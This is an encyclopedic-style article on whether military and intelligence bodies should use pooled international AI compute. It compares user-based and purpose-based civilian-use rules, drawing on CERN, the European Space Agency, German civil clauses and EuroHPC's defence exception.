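# Military and Security-Agency Users of Shared International AI Compute

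## What shared AI compute is and who counts as a military user

Shared international AI compute, or pooled compute, is AI computing capacity that several states pay for or supply and that approved users share under common rules. No such facility serves the whole world. Governments have pooled scientific computers within a country or region, and researchers have proposed wider arrangements, some as part of a treaty that would also limit how much computing power each state or company may hold. The most contested applicants to a facility open to many states would be military users (defence ministries, armed services and bodies that work for them) and security agencies (intelligence services, and police or interior bodies with national security duties). The scope of the term "military user" is also disputed.

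### Compute, and what a cap would limit

Compute, or computing power, for AI comes mostly from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. In training, the chips process large amounts of data and adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a model. In inference, they run the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and often measure hardware in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. Each user of a shared machine gets access time, a share of its running hours.

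Chips are a practical starting point for governments that want some control over AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, from the British research centre GovAI, lists four features that make compute governable: large projects are easy to detect, operators can shut users out, chips and operations are easy to measure, and the supply chain is highly concentrated. The power to shut users out matters most for access rules, because an operator can refuse someone time on a chip, while data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to withhold.

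A global compute cap would be an agreed limit on how much AI computing capacity states or firms may hold or use. It could be a FLOP cap or a hardware cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) defines a FLOP cap as a limit on the total operations a researcher or developer may use in a given period. A hardware cap limits the chips themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

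The limits are consistent with each other, because a small unmonitored cluster could not reach the banned scale in any useful time. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Sixteen of them running at 40 percent of that speed would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. The limits are also low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives 10²⁶ as the usual level at which regulators apply extra scrutiny.

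Other designs limit different things. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposed agreements and found caps on chip production in two of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses a limit on how many chips can exchange data during one training run. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap only the share of compute a company uses to make models more capable, at 15 percent in their worked example.

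No global cap is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. In September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The same weekend President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since become associated with a plan for common limits on what models can do, rather than how many chips their makers own. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomed the idea and argued that anything less than a global agreement would fail.

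### Why anyone would offer a shared facility

Companies already own most of the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the firms that own them. Universities have very little. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, while a typical academic in a survey that year could use about four chips at a time. A cap would keep some version of this distribution in place, and states that started late would give up the chance to catch up by agreeing to it.

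Offering access to shared compute is one way to persuade countries to sign an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract other countries with security benefits and with "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". They do not specify which uses are allowed, and a defence ministry would want to know before advising its government to join. Under the 16-chip rule, a company with a modest cluster would have to move it into a monitored facility or rent space in one. A state could own and run such a facility itself, under inspection, but a state with no large data centre would have few alternatives to a shared one.

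Mid-sized economies have a reason to pool their machines even without a cap. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), from the University of Oxford, warns that states that hold back from frontier AI to avoid dependence on foreign suppliers may fall behind in productivity, science and military operations. It proposes that they combine their computing capacity and build competitive models together. Since the military gap is one of the reasons for pooling, it is hard to assume that such a facility would be civilian.

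Despite the shortage, a state without a frontier data centre still has options. A United Nations scientific panel, in a brief covered by Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), pointed out that countries can adapt openly available models at modest cost, using rented compute and local data. That would serve a health ministry well enough, but it would be less attractive to an intelligence service, which would have to put its data on someone else's machine.

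Smaller versions of pooled compute exist. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) names several as models, including the US National AI Research Resource, Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure and the European Union's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC. It also calls for facilities with an explicit mandate to serve developing countries. The pilot of the US resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the UN Development Programme and GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, signed a partnership in 2026 whose aims include better access to compute in Africa.

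Politics may push any larger effort towards rival blocs. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a leaked letter in which the State Department warned 35 partner nations that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. Hsiao reported that Xi Jinping had meanwhile offered developing economies a China-led network for open-source AI.

*Who Can Change Course?* (2026) says that the public value of shared compute depends on the rules for accessing and operating it. It recommends that operators allocate time to projects chosen for scientific merit, small and medium-sized firms, and public missions. A defence ministry could argue that defence is a public mission, and these criteria are too general to settle whether it qualifies.

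### The applicants, from a navy to a firm with one contract

The bodies that might apply differ a great deal in how close they stand to the armed forces.

| Applicant | Tie to defence or security | A request it might make |
|---|---|---|
| Armed service | Is part of the military | Ocean and weather forecasts |
| Defence ministry's research agency | Funds or conducts research for the ministry | Machine translation |
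| Intelligence service | Serves political leaders, commanders or both | Search across foreign-language text |
| Police body | Enforces the law, sometimes with national security duties | Detection of online fraud |
| Private arms maker | Sells weapons to governments | A quieter engine for airliners |
| State-owned conglomerate with a defence arm | Builds weapons in one subsidiary and civilian goods in others | Freight scheduling |
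| University with defence laboratories | Does military research in some of its departments | Protein structures |
| Civilian firm with one defence contract | Counts the military as one customer among many | A customer-service assistant |

The order follows institutional distance, which is only a rough guide to how much weapons work a body does. A private arms maker may contribute more to a war than a defence research agency that spends its budget on medicine. National arrangements also make some bodies hard to assign to a single row. The CIA is a civilian agency, while the National Security Agency is part of the US Department of Defense. France's gendarmes police the countryside but belong to the armed forces. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, as well as departments unconnected to it.

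Most people would find the top row easy to decide, whichever way they decided it, but the lower half needs a precise rule. If one subsidiary of a state-owned group builds missiles, a sister company that makes trains may share only an owner with it, or may also share engineers and a computing budget. Defence contracts include supplying accounting software to a barracks as well as supplying targeting software. Such ties are especially hard to assess in China, where a policy of military-civil fusion joins the civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology.

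### Two ways to draw the line

A civilian-use clause is a rule in a treaty, law or contract that limits a shared resource to non-military work. It can rely on a user test, which admits or excludes applicants based on who they are, who owns them or whom they supply, or on a purpose test, which admits or excludes work based on what it is for, regardless of who does it. The founding convention of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses a purpose test.

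Suppose a navy requests time to run a weather model, and a university with no defence ties requests time to train a model that picks targets for artillery. An operator applying a user test that bars armed services would reject the navy and accept the university. An operator applying a purpose test would do the reverse, at least if weather forecasting counts as civilian work. That classification is debatable, because the same forecast can help fishing boats avoid a storm and help an admiral decide when to sail.

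Neither project would run at a facility that required applicants to pass both tests, but both would run at one that accepted applicants who passed either. The choice of test also determines what the operator has to find out. For a user test, it needs ownership records, customer lists and a sense of how far down the supply chain to look, and an excluded body can try to evade the test by applying through a subsidiary or a sympathetic academic. For a purpose test, it needs to understand the work itself, usually from the applicant's own description. Neither test addresses displacement, in which shared compute for civilian work frees a state's own compute for military work.

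### Why purpose is hard to see in AI training

Dual use means having both civilian and military applications. Nearly all technology fits this definition, so the label alone does little to distinguish one technology from another. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) distinguished between technologies by measuring how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and the economy as a whole depend on it. They rated 24 technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, and examined whether states had managed to limit them by treaty.

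Warships were easy to tell from civilian ships because they had heavy guns and armour that no cargo vessel carried, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not provide for inspections. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy, so states could let inspectors in without exposing much else. Military space technology was hard to tell from civilian space technology, and inspections would have exposed much more. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it did not belong there.

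Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to resemble satellites, whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. If a research group used several hundred shared chips for two weeks to train a model that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs, the operator would see ordinary software, a large collection of images and chips under heavy load. A traffic-planning project would look the same. The group could then copy the model's weights and take them home. A short further round of training on pictures of tanks, on a few chips somewhere else, could adapt the model for targeting, whereas a cargo ship needs months in a yard before it is useful as a warship.

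General-purpose models make military and civilian uses harder to tell apart, since a model that summarises medical papers may also summarise intercepted messages without further training. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper that argues against racing to build superintelligence, describes the military and civilian applications of such systems as nearly indistinguishable.

The inspection tools that researchers have designed for a compute cap would be of limited help in identifying military use. Seven of the eight agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared provide for on-site inspectors. Three would rerun declared workloads to check the declarations, which can confirm what code produced a model but not how its owner intends to use it. Only two would require compute providers to verify who their customers are, which makes sense because the agreements are meant to catch forbidden training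 runs regardless of who is behind them.

Some work can be recognised from its data. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that chips with built-in controls could try to detect and block training on certain risky biological data. It also raises what it calls a more speculative possibility, a chip that locks itself when it detects that it is steering a military drone. Neither measure would do much about a language model trained on ordinary text. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear treaties, where trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance.

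Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI by treaty face insurmountable challenges. Their argument concerns rivals who must inspect each other's programmes at home, so it applies only partly to a shared facility. The operator of a shared facility owns the machine and, unlike a foreign inspector, can make disclosure a condition of access. A university may not mind showing its code and data to an international staff, but an intelligence service almost certainly would. A strict enough purpose test might therefore deter intelligence services even if the rules didn't mention them.

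States have written rules of both kinds for laboratories, supercomputers and nuclear fuel, and courts and companies have had to decide what counts as a military tie. The following sections cover which of the eight applicants those rules let in, who checked, and what happened to the limits on military use when governments began to want more for defence.

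## CERN and the European Space Agency: treaty clauses on peaceful work

The founding treaty of CERN, the laboratory near Geneva, has had a civilian-use clause since 1954. The European Space Agency (ESA), through which more than twenty countries build satellites and rockets together, has had its own clause since 1975. Neither wording has changed. CERN still turns military projects away, while ESA now runs a programme with defence users in mind. Much of the difference stems from a few words in each treaty and from CERN's duty to make its results public.

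### Work for military requirements

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and research essentially related to it. A sentence in the same paragraph provides that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its experimental and theoretical results or make them generally available in some other way. The member states revised the convention in 1971 to allow for a second laboratory and a larger accelerator, but they left that sentence as it was in the original text, which appears in the treaty series of Britain's foreign ministry, now the FCDO (1960).

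Article II restricts the purpose of CERN's work and does not mention defence ministries, arms makers or weapons laboratories. A physicist employed by a weapons laboratory can therefore do research at CERN, provided that the research does not serve a military requirement. In the French version, CERN refrains from any activity "à fins militaires" (for military purposes). In a chapter of *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), the theoretical physicist John Ellis writes that the French is perhaps clearer than the English. Altmann, Amaldi and their colleagues belong to the Science4Peace Forum, a group of scientists campaigning to keep civilian research civilian.

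Article II's list of permitted activities matters as much as its ban on military work. CERN may run accelerators, study cosmic rays, do theoretical physics, and train and exchange scientists. A navy's request for an ocean forecast or a defence agency's request for machine translation would fall outside this list even if the ban did not exist. CERN therefore faces few of the dual-use cases that a data centre full of general-purpose chips would face every week.

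During the Vietnam War, the difference between a person's work at CERN and their work elsewhere became awkward. *The Protest that Never Was*, by Hof, Ienna and Turchetti, recounts that the Nobel laureate Murray Gell-Mann, a regular guest, was advising the US government on bombing strategy while he studied quarks in Geneva. His advice had nothing to do with the laboratory, so Article II gave no ground for sending him away. Staff members signed a petition against the American strikes, and the managers made it seem as if the petition had never existed.

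The managers could rely on staff rules from 1955 that barred public political activity that conflicted with a person's duties to CERN. In 1964, 900 workers had already signed a petition for the release of political prisoners in South Africa, and the director-general, Victor Weisskopf, had stopped its promoter from publicising it. In these cases, at least, CERN controlled its staff's politics more closely than its guests' defence work.

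### From atomic secrecy to open physics, 1949 to 1954

The atomic bomb made governments eager to fund nuclear science after the war, but it also made them want to keep that work secret and national. Kowarski (1961), one of CERN's founders, describes the solution he helped plan in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*. Scientists would choose a field close enough to atomic energy to benefit national programmes indirectly, but far enough from uranium fission to avoid the secrecy. High-energy physics, the study of particles produced in violent collisions, met both conditions.

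The Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont had concluded by 1946 that European unity and the control of nuclear energy belonged together, according to Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025). In a message to a European cultural conference in Lausanne in December 1949, the physicist Louis de Broglie proposed an international laboratory with more money than any national one. The conference's resolution stressed the peaceful side of nuclear science. Six months later the American physicist Isidor Rabi made a similar proposal at UNESCO's meeting in Florence.

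Rabi wanted CERN to have an accelerator but no reactor. Krige (2004) explains in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* that Rabi expected any government with a stake in atomic power to guard its own programme, and its private dealings with Washington, rather than share a reactor with its neighbours. A reactor would also have excluded West Germany, because Allied law had prohibited reactor construction and applied nuclear physics there. Krige points out in *CERN's early history revisited* that French planners were nevertheless actively promoting one. An accelerator laboratory let German physicists recover their standing inside an organisation that confined them to non-military research.

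American officials had more self-interested reasons to like an open laboratory. President Truman had just backed the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of his American colleagues on war work. Meanwhile, Europeans could continue basic physics and publish what they found. Alan Waterman, the director of the US National Science Foundation, told a government commission in 1952 that radar, the atomic bomb and jet aircraft had all grown out of research in other countries. Krige adds that CERN could be used for informal intelligence gathering, because American visitors could discreetly learn how capable their foreign colleagues were.

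CERN thus had military value to the United States, which was not a member, although the laboratory did no military work. This was displacement on a large scale, because Europeans would do the civilian research and free American physicists to build weapons. Article II does not prevent this, and it is hard to see how any clause on the use of a single facility could.

Eleven governments signed a provisional agreement in February 1952, and their council worked on a permanent convention in the first half of 1953. Delegates of nine countries signed the convention in Paris on 1 July 1953, according to CERN's timeline, and it entered into force on 29 September 1954. When a British minister described the treaty to Parliament in the summer of 1953, he said that CERN would publish its results but did not mention the military clause (Hansard, 1953).

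Promises of openness did not convince everyone. No government in Eastern Europe responded to the invitation to the founding conference. An anonymous 1953 pamphlet called the laboratory an American plan to take control of science and complained that its planners had excluded communist physicists such as Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Geneva's communist party also opposed the project, but more than 70 percent of the canton's voters approved it in a referendum.

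### How the duty to publish enforces the clause

The convention has articles on money, votes, disputes and withdrawal, and none on inspectors. Publication does much of their job.

An institute that wanted to use a CERN detector for a measurement of interest to a warhead designer would have to join one of the international teams that run the detectors. ALICE, an experiment that collides heavy nuclei to study matter at extreme temperatures, gives every member and associate institute access to all of its data and software. Foreign rivals could therefore see the measurement as soon as the institute did, and the results would then be published in a journal. This openness gives institutes a strong reason not to do secret work at CERN, so nobody needs to establish their intentions.

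Ellis considers the duty to publish a significant obstacle to working with institutes that do military or dual-use research. He also describes two cases of screening. On a visit abroad with a CERN director-general, he left a promising meeting for a few minutes and returned to find the mood had turned unfriendly, because the hosts had revealed that they worked on military lasers. In the other case, CERN looked into an institute that had asked to collaborate, found that it worked on ballistic missiles, and ended the discussion. Ellis names neither institute, so his accounts are hard to check.

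Contracts also restrict military use of CERN's results. About 12,000 outside researchers from over 100 countries use CERN. Non-member countries sign cooperation agreements that allow them to use the results for non-military purposes only, and the agreements for individual experiments contain similar wording. Ellis admits that it is difficult to monitor whether every visiting scientist complies.

The promise about use is also in tension with the duty to publish. A physicist whose government has signed an agreement may not apply the results to a weapon, but a weapons engineer in any country can read the same paper without having made that promise. Publication exposes secret projects, but it cannot keep knowledge from armies, as Waterman's list of inventions shows. Article III of CERN's convention also lets a member state withhold any information whose release it considers contrary to its security,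 so a weapons laboratory can learn at CERN without revealing anything about its work at home.

### Weapons laboratories on the member lists

Ellis writes that, to his knowledge, CERN has always applied its rule strictly and has refused partners involved in military research. He describes an exception for sites where a fence separates military groups from civilian ones, where only the civilians may work with CERN. The public records of the experiments suggest that CERN has been less strict in practice.

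The clearest case is the Russian Federal Nuclear Center in Sarov, known as VNIIEF, which designed the first Soviet atomic bomb and still develops nuclear warheads. The ALICE Collaboration's *Institutes*, dated May 2020, lists it as a full member. The website of ALICE PHOS, the group responsible for one of the experiment's photon detectors, also lists Sarov among its institutes. *Production of light (anti)nuclei in pp collisions at √s = 13 TeV* (2021) includes Sarov among the institutes in its author list.

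Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, have also worked on ALICE. Los Alamos was listed as an associate member in 2020 and is still on a later list, the ALICE Collaboration's *39 countries, 167 institutes, 1836 members*. Lawrence Livermore is on neither list, but it was one of the institutes behind *ALICE EMCal Physics Performance Report* (Abeysekara, Allen and colleagues, 2010), a report to the US Department of Energy on a new ALICE detector. At CMS, another of CERN's large experiments, the authors' institutes in November 2026 included Beihang University and the University of Science and Technology of China, as *Probing the charm-quark dead cone effect in heavy ion collisions* (Belyaev, Gevorgyan and colleagues, 2026) shows.

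| Institute | Work beyond particle physics | Place in a CERN experiment |
|---|---|---|
| VNIIEF, Sarov | Russian nuclear warheads | Full member of ALICE in 2020 |
| Los Alamos | American nuclear warheads | Associate member of ALICE in 2020 |
| Lawrence Livermore | American nuclear warheads | Authors' institute in a 2009 ALICE report |
| Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, Mumbai | India's civilian and military nuclear programmes | Associate member of ALICE in 2020 |
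| China Institute of Atomic Energy, Beijing | Reactor research within China's state nuclear corporation | Full member of ALICE in 2020 |
| Beihang University, Beijing | Aerospace engineering, including defence research | Authors' institute at CMS in 2026 |

None of these entries is evidence of a breach. An author list identifies a physicist's employer, and a physicist from Sarov may only have helped to run a photon detector at CERN, which Article II allows. The lists are harder to reconcile with a policy of refusing military institutes. CERN may have turned some away and accepted others, perhaps by treating a physics group inside a weapons laboratory as civilian. CERN probably admitted Sarov deliberately, because its research director normally signs the agreement for each full member of ALICE.

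CERN has admitted counterparts to some of the eight applicants for shared compute: universities with defence laboratories, scientists from a branch of a state-owned nuclear group, and staff of government weapons laboratories. It could be this open because they all came to do particle physics, and everyone else there could see their work.

### Russia, Belarus and the institute at Dubna

CERN kept up its ties with Soviet science through the Cold War. It exchanged scientists with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow. In July 1967 its director-general, Bernard Gregory, signed an agreement in Moscow to provide materials and know-how for work at a large new accelerator in Serpukhov. Before 2022, CERN had excluded only one country, the rump Yugoslavia of Serbia and Montenegro, in 1993, under a binding decision of the UN Security Council.

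After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN suspended its collaborations with Russian and Belarusian institutes. At the end of 2023 the CERN Council, which is made up of member states' representatives, decided not to renew the cooperation agreements when they expired in 2024, as Altmann and colleagues report. JINR, as an international organisation, kept its agreement under restrictive conditions.

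Scientists continued to work on the experiments in the meantime, but some of their institutes became harder to identify. *Performance of the ALICE Electromagnetic Calorimeter* (2022) lists one affiliation only as "An institution covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN". Its authors include an N. Zaviyalov, apparently the physicist whom ALICE had listed two years earlier, with a slightly different spelling, as the contact for Sarov. If outsiders use public author lists to check who uses CERN, omitting institutes' names makes the lists less useful.

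The Council made its decision because of what the Russian and Belarusian states had done, rather than because of military work. VNIIEF's work on warheads had not excluded it before the war, and the cut-off covered ordinary universities such as St Petersburg State University as well as weapons laboratories. JINR stayed, although it is in Russia. The Council did not need Article II to act, because the convention lets it decide general policy, by simple majority unless the text requires more.

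The Science4Peace Forum objects that these are the first sanctions on scientists without a Security Council mandate. It says CERN has lost knowledge and resources, that many of those expelled would refuse to return, and that their frustration may push some of them into military research. The paper gives no figures for these claims. The prediction about military research is a guess, but a plausible one, because a physicist who can no longer publish with foreign colleagues has fewer civilian options.

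A global facility would have to decide whether expelling a country requires a Security Council mandate. If a council of member states can expel a country on its own judgement, every applicant's access depends on their government's standing with the others. But Russia, the United States, China, France and Britain can each veto Security Council decisions, so a rule that required such a mandate would never apply to the countries with the largest armies and most of the AI chips.

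The Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium has tried a narrower rule. Since December 2024 it has reviewed its international collaborations, and it reportedly stops those that both have dual-use potential and include a partner in a country with a poor record on human rights or international law. Its list of such countries includes Iran, Israel and Russia. Under a rule like this, a Russian hospital could still take part in a study of heart disease. Someone would still have to decide which countries to list, and in a facility with global membership the choice could cause a bitter dispute.

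### Civil clauses at DESY and the German universities

Some German institutions have rules like CERN's, called civil clauses. The oldest dates from 1946, when the occupying powers banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin, which had contributed to the V2 rocket. The nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe adopted one ten years later under Allied pressure. More than 70 German universities and research institutions have a civil clause today, and most adopted it voluntarily.

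Governments, however, have begun to encourage research with military uses. In early 2024 the European Commission called for more research with both civilian and military aims, and Germany's research ministry proposed funding incentives for cooperation between civilian and military institutions. Bavaria passed a law the same year that encourages universities to work with the army and bans civil clauses. Germany's coalition government, which took office in 2025, has promised to remove obstacles to dual-use research.

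DESY, a national accelerator laboratory in Hamburg and a close partner of CERN, had committed itself to peaceful goals in its guiding principles. In June 2024 its directorate opened a discussion on whether to allow military research, and opponents quickly started a petition. Alexander Glazov, a DESY physicist, argues that military projects would restrict open access and make a laboratory in a large city a possible target. He also expects foreign partners to stop investing. Russia paid about 27 percent of the construction cost of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser that DESY operates, and Glazov doubts that others would make such a contribution to a site with military work. If Germany needs more military research, he would build separate facilities for it, away from cities.

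His prediction about partners sounds too strong. American weapons laboratories attract many foreign collaborators, and several European countries do military and civilian research in the same universities. His point about staff is more persuasive. People took jobs at DESY on the understanding that they would not work on weapons, and if the policy changed they would have to accept it or leave. Ellis thinks DESY could perhaps keep its links with CERN by putting up a fence, but fears that the place would never be the same.

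Some opponents of civil clauses object on legal grounds. A joint committee of Germany's main research funder and its national academy has discussed whether a civil clause may conflict with the constitution, which protects freedom of research. A scientist who wants to work on radar for the army can plausibly claim that freedom. Supporters of the clauses reply that scientists are not free either if a shortage of civilian money drives them to defence contracts. The Science Council of Japan took a similar view in 2017, two years after Japan's defence ministry set up a fund for university research. It objected to government intervention in the funded projects and asked for more money for civilian work with unrestricted publication.

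The Belgian region of Flanders has loosened its limits on public funding for military research in stages. From the 1990s, it effectively barred such funding at civilian institutions. In 2018 it began to allow the funding if the research did not support offensive weapons, and it has since relaxed the rules further.

CERN is much better protected against this kind of change. Every member state would have to accept an amendment to Article II in writing, so a single government could block the removal of the ban on military work. DESY, by contrast, can revise its principles without asking any foreign government, and the Bavarian legislature could override the state's universities with an ordinary law.

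### The European Space Agency's looser wording

Article II of the ESA Convention commits members to cooperate in space "for exclusively peaceful purposes", but they have moved towards defence without amending the treaty. The clause has proved much more flexible than CERN's, although its wording sounds stricter.

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether "peaceful" in space means non-military, which would bar a spy satellite, or non-aggressive, which would permit one. The United States has favoured the non-aggressive reading since the beginning of the space age. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for exclusively peaceful purposes and bans military bases and weapons tests there, but it expressly allows military personnel to take part in scientific research. It therefore also restricts activities by their purpose rather than by who carries them out.

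In its first decades, ESA worked mainly on science, weather, telecommunications and launchers. Its role in security grew with Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, which ESA helped to design and build. Galileo has an encrypted service for government-authorised users, who can include armed forces. The same signal can guide an ambulance or an armoured vehicle, so one could still describe the satellites as civilian infrastructure with some military users.

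ESA's ministers went further at a meeting in Bremen in November 2025. They approved a record package of about €22 billion, including more than €1 billion for European Resilience from Space, a programme to give governments better satellite imagery, navigation and communications for security and defence. This required no amendment to the convention, because a satellite that watches for an invasion serves a peaceful purpose if "peaceful" is read as "non-aggressive". Most defence ministries would also describe their own work as peaceful in that sense.

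CERN's phrase "military requirements" leaves less room for defensive military work than ESA's "peaceful purposes". A satellite requested by a defence ministry meets a military requirement, even if the ministry intends it only for defence. States that want to keep military projects out of a shared facility would therefore do better to copy CERN's wording, while "peaceful purposes" would suit states that want to leave the question open for later.

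ESA's experience also shows the limits of publication as a check. Its scientists publish their findings, but navigation and imaging services send signals and pictures to customers, who do not publish how they use them. AI inference is closer to such a service than to an experiment, because a user submits questions and receives answers.

### Article II in a data centre

CERN's principles for the use of AI also restrict it to non-military purposes. They cover how CERN's own people use AI in their physics work, which is much easier to decide than which outsiders may use a machine for purposes of their own choosing. Proposals for an international AI laboratory often use CERN's name. Such a facility could also adopt the text of Article II, but the duty to publish would work differently there.

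A requirement to publish would deter intelligence services, but it would also be a problem for the many civilian AI users with confidential information. An arms maker designing a quieter airliner engine would have trade secrets to protect. A firm training a customer-service assistant on its clients' messages could not release the data, and a hospital could not publish its patients' scans. A university that trained a model of protein structures would publish willingly. A navy might also be willing to publish an ocean forecast, although the operator would then have to decide whether the forecast met a military requirement.

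Publishing the models would also create a danger that publishing particle physics rarely does. An engineer would need years to turn the findings in a CERN paper into a weapon, if that were possible at all, but could use a model's weights the day they were downloaded. If the facility made every user release its weights, the armies it had refused to admit could use them too. If it instead made users publish only their methods and test results, outsiders would learn less about what a model could do, so publication would be a weaker check.

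The obvious substitute is confidential disclosure, in which users would show their data and code only to the operator's staff. Article VI of the CERN convention offers a useful rule for such a staff, since it bars them from taking instructions from any government and bars member states from trying to influence them. A company might accept inspectors on those terms, as it already trusts auditors and cloud providers. But a rival power would worry that one of the inspectors was a spy, and it would have some reason to, given what Krige writes about the uses Washington saw for CERN.

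The operator could let users choose between publishing their work in return for cheaper access and submitting to inspection. Most academic work could then run with little supervision, and inspectors could concentrate on companies and ministries. The inspectors would need to know enough machine learning to recognise a military project from its code and data, a skill CERN has never had to hire for.

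## EuroHPC: civilian supercomputers with a defence exception

EuroHPC is the closest working example of pooled compute. The European Union and participating countries, some outside the Union, use it to jointly buy supercomputers and divide the access time according to what they have paid. From 2021 its rules required the machines to focus on civilian work, with an exception for cases the Union considered essential to its security and defence. In January 2026 the Union's member governments removed the civilian focus but kept the exception. They also created a legal basis for AI gigafactories, much larger data centres in which private companies are likely to hold most of the access time.

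### How Europe divides a supercomputer

EuroHPC, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, is a public body that the European Union runs with its partners. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) sets its current rules and lets it operate until the end of 2033. The Union pays up to half the cost of buying and running a high-end supercomputer and receives up to half of the access time. For a mid-range one, the limit is 35 percent. The host country receives the rest, or shares it with any other countries that helped pay. If the Union paid 50 percent, the host 30 percent and a neighbour 20 percent, the Union would get half of the access time and the two governments would decide how to split the other half.

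Researchers and companies apply for the Union's time through open calls, and independent experts judge the applications. Time is free for public bodies and for small firms working on their own innovations. Most users must share what they learn under open-science rules, which resemble CERN's duty to publish except that they exempt those small firms. Companies that want time for ordinary commercial work pay market prices, and together they may use no more than 20 percent of the Union's time on each machine.

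In June 2024 the Council let EuroHPC acquire and run AI factories, centres built around supercomputers suited to AI. The largest would have up to 25,000 advanced AI processors. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) describes this capacity as sufficient only for "middle-range AI models".

### The civilian focus of 2021

Article 16(1) of the 2021 regulation opened the supercomputers to public and private users and required their use to "focus on civilian applications". This purpose test applied to the whole machine, including the hours that belonged to national governments. It was much weaker than CERN's ban on work for military requirements. A supercomputer used 90 percent of the time for climate models and drug design would still have a civilian focus, so a lawyer could argue that an occasional military project was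 allowed.

One of the regulation's recitals extended the civilian category to cybersecurity applications "that may be of dual use". (Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, help courts interpret it but create no rights.) Neither Article 16 nor Article 17 explains how to classify anything else.

The clause did not exclude applicants for being military bodies. An arms maker could apply with a project to design a quieter airliner engine, and a university with defence laboratories could apply with research on protein structures. A navy's ocean forecast would have been harder to classify, as it would be under almost any test based on a project's purpose.

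Enforcement depended mostly on the experts who read the applications. After an award, the organisation that hosts the machine has to audit its operating costs and its users' hours, and it reports every year to the Governing Board, which represents the Union and the participating countries. An audit can show that a research group used 2,000 hours, but not that the group trained its vehicle-recognition model for the artillery. National shares of computing time had even less protection, because EuroHPC's calls and expert reviews cover only the Union's share.

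### Who can invoke the defence exception

Article 17(9) lets the Union bypass the calls. At the Union's request, EuroHPC's executive director "shall grant direct access" to initiatives that the Union considers essential for health, climate or other emergency services, to crisis management, and to cases it "considers essential for its security and defence". The Union decides what is essential, and the director has no stated power to refuse. According to a recital, the access may be temporary or permanent, so a defence project could in principle keep it for years.

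A single country cannot invoke the exception. If the Polish defence ministry wanted to train a model that detects drones, it would have to persuade the Union to make the request. Article 17 does not specify which institution acts for the Union here, but it is probably the Commission, which already does so when a project seeks special access because it is strategic for the Union. In one such case, according to a EuroHPC JU decision, the executive director first assessed the request's relevance, and the Commission then gave an opinion on whether the initiative was strategic. The director then checked the technical side, and the Governing Board discussed the result before deciding. The supercomputers concerned included MeluXina in Luxembourg and JUPITER in Germany.

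The defence route has fewer steps. The Governing Board writes the conditions in advance, and the executive director then acts on each request without a vote. The board could use those conditions to cap the hours or require notice. This gives participating countries some influence over the exception, but not over individual cases.

It is also unclear whether the exception covers all of a supercomputer's access time or only the Union's share. Article 17(9) refers to the supercomputers without qualification, but the heading of Article 17 limits the article to the Union's access time. The narrower reading seems more natural, since the broader one would let the Union take hours that national governments had paid for.

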